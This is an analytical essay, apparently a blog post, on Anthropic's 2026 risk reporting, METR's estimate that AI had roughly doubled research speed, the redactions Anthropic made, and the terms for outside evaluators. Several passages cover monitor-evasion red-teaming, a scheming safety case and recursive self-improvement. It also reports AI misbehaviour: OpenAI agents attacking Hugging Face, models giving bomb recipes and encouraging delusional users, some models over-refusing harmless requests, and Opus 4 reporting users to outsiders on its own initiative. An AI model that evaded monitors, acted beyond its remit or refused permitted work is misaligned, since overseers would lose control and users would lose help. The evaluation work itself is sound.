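Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's review, counted four kinds of risk, none rated above "low". Two of them, misalignment and known chemical and biological weapons, had risen. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before. Its best tests of research tasks no longer helped much, because the models already scored near the maximum.

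By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That qualification was important because a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if it suggests further acceleration, crosses the threshold for automated research in the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR calls this an early-warning threshold. By the time Anthropic reaches it, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explained. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

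According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, which it gave to METR. The company's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

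The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it suggests a more comfortable margin than Anthropic had. This imprecision favours the company. If Anthropic's estimate was 1.97 and its error followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would reduce this chance somewhat.

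In 2025, Anthropic applied stricter precautions to Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. It treated a similar doubt differently in August 2026, when it considered it plausible that its research had doubled in speed but reported that it didn't believe it had reached the relevant threshold.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

Anthropic had already arranged for a check by METR, whose staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic refused a small number of requests that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR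 neither asked for nor received access to the company's unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

On 5 November, METR published two documents, one estimating how fast Anthropic was progressing in October and the other reviewing the company's claims about the models it had on 15 July. A finding that progress had doubled by October would not, on its own, show that Anthropic was wrong about July.

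For the October estimate, METR compared how quickly the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since that month (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years' progress at its earlier rate in one year. Mowshowitz reprinted the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

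The interval includes figures well below and well above two, so the test scores don't show whether the pace of progress had doubled. METR also considered other evidence and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and its team did not fully agree.

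Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's figure was higher because it included data from new models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone with only the public models could still have argued that there had been one large jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

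The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would normally produce a one-off improvement. If the analysis allows for that, the remaining acceleration is about 1.4. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from other developers, and it offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or its models might be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are, in which case the comparison would understate their progress.

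| Source of the estimate | How much faster progress had become |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.4 times |
| METR, range across different methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

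80,000 Hours reported that most of METR's alternative methods still gave a figure of around two. It also described replies to the sceptics from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and the economist Karthik Tadepalli. Shlegeris said the test scores were just the part of METR's analysis that Anthropic had not redacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. Tadepalli used public data to check the comparison with other companies. He had expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced. His check is valuable because it didn't depend on Anthropic's permission, although it could cover only part of METR's case.

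All these figures come from tasks that are easy to grade, such as coding problems with a right answer. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to grade. METR thought the index could also understate progress, since it had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A company can speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as hiring more people. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

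If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. So Anthropic's overall pace could have doubled even if AI alone had not quite doubled it. The policy, as Anthropic reworded it, covers the overall pace and whether it is likely to keep increasing. The cause still matters to whether it keeps increasing, because a company gains from a hiring spree only once, whereas a better model can help build the next one. METR also found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the work and was not confident.

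Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought. An individual's productivity is also different from a company's pace of research. If a project's time is split equally between writing code and waiting for experiments, and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.85 times as fast.

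METR had been just as wary of the February survey, which had pointed to a reassuring conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team also had not expected to find substantial acceleration. It therefore seems unlikely that they were looking for an alarming result.

### Whether the models of July had crossed the threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low. It also called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", but did not find that Anthropic was wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of her colleagues' report, went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She was writing in November, with evidence about models that did not exist in July.

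METR and Anthropic also used different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. When Anthropic introduced the doubling in February, its baseline was AI progress from 2018 to 2024. If progress was slower in that earlier period than in METR's, Anthropic would have reached double the old rate sooner than METR's figures imply. But METR also warned that Anthropic's own early growth might have been unusually low, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the recent acceleration.

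The low catastrophic risk is compatible with the crossed threshold, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is present. If Anthropic missed the crossing in July, people were not necessarily less safe that month, but the company had less time to strengthen its precautions before the next models arrived.

In its August report, Anthropic appears to have made a cautious judgement about an uncertain number and then published it without conveying enough of the uncertainty. It would be hard to call this concealment, because Anthropic gave METR the private estimate that undermined its public wording. Co-founder McCandlish said the company had started arranging the review earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate. If the company had hoped to stay below the threshold on paper, it would have done better not to invite outside reviewers.

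### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's reports. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted information. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

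According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reprinted. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. But he thought publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would give rivals a roadmap and make the risks worse. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

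Both reasons are plausible, and they are hard to separate because the same details would help reckless and careful competitors. The redactions don't seem to have made the company look safer. METR said the redacted evidence had made it take the doubling more seriously, so readers might have been more alarmed if they had seen all of it.

METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Another reviewer might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same records. Readers can now rely on METR instead of only on Anthropic, but they have to do so without seeing most of METR's reasons.

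Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no company had hidden anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Redactions may matter more for evidence about the speed of research because that evidence is much more useful to competitors. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena the full November report, which would let a second group examine the evidence without giving it to rivals, though that group would need expert help to interpret it.

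### How Anthropic changed its position

Five days after METR's reviews appeared, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. METR had finished its work at the company before Anthropic first warned that it might soon meet the threshold. METR therefore probably influenced the decision, although Anthropic's own researchers were following the same figures.

In the filing, Anthropic announced its conclusion without the analysis McCandlish had promised. 80,000 Hours noted that Anthropic had told investors only that it was evaluating the implications.

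On 30 November, Amodei published an essay about the delay to Anthropic's next model, which clarified some of the company's precautions. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if unsatisfied with its progress by January. The company also exempted safety work from its 14-day wait before a new model can help develop its successors. Amodei thought that current AI could not build its own successor without people, but might be able to soon.

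Anthropic changed its assessment from "not yet" to "met" in less than three months. Some of that change may reflect real progress, since the company finished training two more models after the August report. But METR calculated 1.97 from figures Anthropic already had in August, so the new models cannot fully explain the change.

### Right conclusions and weak support

METR has agreed with Anthropic's rating of catastrophic risk in each of these cases. This is good for the company's reputation, but it is limited evidence of how often Anthropic would pass a dangerous model, because METR thought all these models posed low risk. The research threshold is the only case here in which a model was close to the threshold or past it, and Anthropic publicly reported that the threshold had not been crossed.

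The smaller faults also tended to make the models seem safer. Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, overlooked the danger of acceleration short of full automation, and missed some minor misbehaviour in its tests. If these three faults and the August wording had each been equally likely to make the models seem safer or more dangerous, all four would have made them seem safer only one time in 16. But the faults may be related, and a reviewer looking for overlooked dangers is more likely to notice faults of this kind. Ordinary optimism could also explain them, without any dishonesty.

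These reviews covered sabotage and automated research, but not Anthropic's judgement that its models fall short of CB-2, the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's view of the support | Direction of any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible (2025) | Agreed | Disputed parts of the argument | None in the rating |
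| Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible (February 2026) | Agreed | Several claims weak; tests missed minor misbehaviour | Weak support made the model look safer |
| Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low (February 2026) | Agreed, because of later evidence | Inadequate | Weak support made the model look less capable |
| Catastrophic risk from automated research was low (August 2026) | Agreed | Public wording less informative than the private estimate | None in the rating |
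| AI had not yet made research twice as fast (August 2026) | Plausibly past the threshold already | A private figure implied 1.97 | If wrong, understated the acceleration |

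## Whether safety-branded developers report better than their rivals

METR found that several of Anthropic's conclusions were weakly supported, but it has examined rivals' conclusions much less, so this doesn't show that Anthropic reports worse than they do. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The nearest equivalent for OpenAI is a review of the methods it used to test gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download.

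### Why openness brings more faults to light

Suppose outsiders check ten of one developer's claims and fault three, then check two of another's and fault one. The first developer has three times as many known faults, but its fault rate is 30% and its rival's is 50%. Two claims are also too few to show which developer is more reliable. If the second developer's claims were also wrong 30% of the time, outsiders checking two of them would still find at least one fault about half the time.

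Developers can also choose which claims to submit for review. A company with ten claims, three of them faulty, could submit five of the sound ones and get a perfect record. For a fair comparison, the same reviewers would have to choose the claims at each company and apply the same methods.

Incident counts have the same weakness. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported the attorney general's claim that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins from its cybersecurity tests. But these counts cover different kinds of event, and a company that searched less would have fewer incidents to disclose. OpenAI had spent months reviewing what its agents had done, while Anthropic had checked only a tiny fraction of its comparable internal traffic by August.

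METR has run one fairly even comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October another METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reported new vulnerabilities at both companies, so readers have little reason to think that Anthropic, the safety-branded developer, was better defended.

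### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, and in August they published the results on the same day. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Before the tests, both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models.

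A version of Claude did most of the work, playing the user and inventing the surroundings. It started from 250 prompts and held thousands of long conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations without knowing which model had taken part, unless the model identified itself.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were aligned as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. In their detailed results, however, they group o4-mini with the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, such as cooperating with misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed bomb recipes or advice on attacking a sporting event, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did some of this too, but resisted more.

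Anthropic's models did worse on other tests. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage users who seemed delusional. Opus 4 was also slightly more likely than the others to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. But o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. OpenAI's parallel report found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, and that they were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to attempts to bypass their safeguards.

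Anthropic published a result that put a competitor's model level with or ahead of its own, even though the judge was a Claude model that might have favoured other Claude models. This is evidence of its candour. But OpenAI, which has no comparable safety brand, also risked an unfavourable comparison, and the companies showed each other their results before publication.

The exercise also compared how models behave, not how accurately developers describe them. Even that comparison was rough, because Anthropic had developed its tests on Claude and ran Claude without its extended reasoning mode. So Bowman and colleagues offered broad impressions rather than trying to measure the differences precisely.

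### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal, including where they get their training data. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic lists its sources as web crawling, licensing, its own products, paid annotators and data generated by AI models.

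In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Anthropic scored 46 out of 100, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average had fallen from 58 to about 40 in a year. The researchers suggested that large frontier developers score in the middle because they want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to lead. If so, a safety brand has only a modest influence on how much Anthropic discloses. IBM's score shows that a company can be very open without a safety brand, although IBM has fewer secrets about frontier models to protect.

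The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on their safety practices more broadly. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the panel gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, with Anthropic slightly ahead, and Google DeepMind a C. No company got more than a D for its preparations against existential risk. The institute has a connection to Anthropic, because Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led the company's first large funding round, but the experts on the panel set the grades.

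Anthropic's lead in both indices is consistent with a small benefit from its brand. But developers score points on the transparency index for disclosing facts, whether or not their conclusions about risk are correct, so a long system card could score well and still contain a false pass.

### Whether the reports support their conclusions

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published test scores and declared their models safe enough, but mostly did not explain how the scores justified that conclusion. Some of his clearest examples came from the biological tests.

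| Developer | What it concluded | Stein-Perlman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 was close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, but not there yet | o3 matched or beat experts on three of four tests, and OpenAI did not say what result would change its mind |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous abilities | It gave results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison |
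| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter safeguards it gave Opus 4 | It did not explain most of its test thresholds, and being weaker than Opus 4 does not make a model safe |

Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were failing to draw out their models' full abilities. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but did not say why. DeepMind's score on its only test of this kind rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the model had several attempts. In a more extreme case, other researchers repeated a set of hacking tests that Meta had run and raised the score from 5% to 100%.

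He described these examples as cherry-picked, so they are not a fair basis for ranking the companies. They do show that Anthropic shared its rivals' main weakness in mid-2025. Anthropic had written of Sonnet 3.7 that one of its biology tests had become so easy that it could no longer rule out danger, but according to Stein-Perlman, it used the test again for Claude 4 without repeating the warning. Anthropic has since published much longer arguments in its Risk Reports.

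Google DeepMind's fullest argument has also had an outside review. In 2025 DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by secretly pursuing its own aims. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and basic situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

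*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six reviewers, who each spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case. They challenged its premise that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything. If a model could cause similar damage through one privileged system, evidence that it can't act stealthily would not show that it is safe.

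The argument could still succeed if Gemini lacked the necessary situational awareness. But the reviewers thought DeepMind's sources did not establish how much awareness a model would need. DeepMind also had not defined "severe harm" or said whether internal use covered all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it deployed the model or had written it only as research.

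They nevertheless found the safety case unusually explicit and praised DeepMind for releasing its tests. They could attack a particular premise with little further help from the company because DeepMind had written it down. If DeepMind had only stated that the risk was low, it would have avoided most of this criticism but given readers much less reason to believe the claim.

### Why silence can count against a developer

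DeepMind's case suggests that staying vague is safer for a company's image. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why vagueness should fail when outsiders can verify what a company discloses. Sellers in their models can keep quiet about a product's quality, but buyers can check anything the sellers do say, whereas the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model can say anything.

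Suppose again that a model's safety can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If no developer disclosed anything, readers would estimate each model at the average, 0.5. Every developer whose model was above 0.5 would then gain by proving how safe it was. Readers would know that the silent developers' models were between 0 and 0.5, and would estimate them at 0.25. Developers above 0.25 would then gain by doing the same, which would lower the estimate for the rest to 0.125. This would continue until every developer except the one with the most dangerous model had a reason to disclose.

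In practice the process can stop early because a developer may have to reveal trade secrets to prove its claim. If revealing them hurts a developer as much as losing 0.1 on the safety scale, developers below 0.2 stay silent. A developer at exactly 0.2 would end up with 0.1 if it disclosed, and readers would assume the same 0.1 if it said nothing. If the harm is equal to losing 0.3, every developer below 0.6 stays silent, including some with fairly safe models.

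Readers may also not know whether a silent developer has any evidence to disclose. If half of all developers had never run the relevant test, readers could not assume that silence meant a bad result. Developers that had run it and found a safety level below about 0.41 would then prefer to say nothing and be mistaken for those that had not. A company might avoid running a test so that it could honestly say it had no result.

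Outside evaluators can study confidential evidence without publishing it, and they can say whether a developer ran a test. If a developer turns away a competent evaluator, readers have good reason to be suspicious, however careful the developer claims to be.

Despite its safety brand, Anthropic did not always give outside evaluators access to its models. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. The 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* noted that METR seemed to have had no special access to models since then. At that point, METR seemed to have no better access at Anthropic, which already called itself a safety company, than at OpenAI.

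### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic is now more open to METR than OpenAI is. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic published the terms on 15 October, when METR's staff were already there studying the speed of Anthropic's research. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, though Clubic reported that Anthropic sometimes shares design details after an internal review. Clubic also reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to tell METR what they would tell a colleague working on alignment risks.

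Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. These terms limit what Anthropic can hide, but they might not have stopped it from removing most of the important evidence from METR's November report.

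Anthropic did not offer all this at once. In the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. Its brand may have made it more willing to give way, or it may have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of breaking a promise Amodei had made a month earlier. Either way, the public promise seems to have helped METR.

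According to its website, METR's donors include charitable foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But Clubic reports that David Sacks and other critics doubt METR's independence because it grew out of the same AI safety movement as Anthropic. Such ties could make METR's staff more sympathetic to Anthropic, but also quicker to see dangers in its models.

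Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent. It pays Accenture directly for the first phase of work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, although under its own criteria evaluators should not depend on it financially. Anthropic thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. Until then, Accenture has the same conflict of interest as a credit-rating agency paid by the companies it rates.

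### OpenAI's version

Altman matched Amodei's promise the same day, saying that outside evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. It chose METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models.

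Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the access was "nothing like employee level". The terms differ from Anthropic's in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A specific question for each assessor; METR starts with one large training run |
| Internal records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, data and records, with no access to the internal messaging system |
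| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Apollo publishes two reports, with redactions of confidential information but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz's most serious objection was that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

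Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the footnote is in OpenAI's own announcement. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the industry has no standard for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements over time. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

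OpenAI had already let outsiders in at a more difficult time. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it gave two METR employees and a Redwood researcher access to its records. They had only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. But a company that mainly wanted to hide the details would not have invited them. OpenAI also rated its own Astra model at the highest danger level in its framework, so its weaker safety brand has not stopped it from making serious admissions.

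### The three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported his reply that talking to METR was his job.

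KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. All three former employees called on OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

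OpenAI gave a very different account. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. In the statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter that advanced models must stay open to monitoring.

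OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may weaken OpenAI's assessments. An employee who has seen a worrying result must guess how much is safe to tell an evaluator, and will probably say less after seeing the evaluators' main contact lose his job. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Without that help, Apollo may not know which files to request from OpenAI, even if it can read every file it is given.

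### What a brand adds once every developer admits evaluators

Such access may soon be normal. At the end of September the leading American developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI said its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thought this plausible but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's stronger promise.

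Amodei made his promise more than two weeks before the accord, so the accord can't have been his original reason for it. Altman's promise was a response to Amodei's. This is some evidence for the race to the top, because a safety-branded company made its promise first and its main rival felt it had to follow, although with weaker terms.

If every developer admits evaluators, the mere fact of admitting them will no longer distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Readers will have to compare the terms, much as they might compare the guarantees on two cars. They will also have less need to rely on the brand. Suppose a safety brand really does improve a developer's reports, and reduces its false-pass rate from 60% to 45%. In the invented population of 1,000 models, outside checks would then reduce the value of the brand to readers:

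| Share of false passes that evaluators catch | Chance of danger after a pass, with the brand | Without the brand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 6.6% | 1.6 points |
| Half | 2.6% | 3.4% | 0.8 points |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2 points |

A developer with no safety brand whose evaluators catch half of its false passes is a better source than a safety-branded developer that nobody checks. The brand could still matter indirectly if it leads a company to give evaluators better access, as it may have at Anthropic. But readers can then examine that access directly instead of trusting the company's motives.

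Readers still have to trust the developer's word where outside evaluators have little access or cannot publish freely. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It is in the lowest tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. For now, Anthropic's judgement that no Claude model has reached CB-2 gets a weaker outside check than its claims about automated research do, although a mistake about CB-2 could lead to far more deaths than most of the faults METR has found.
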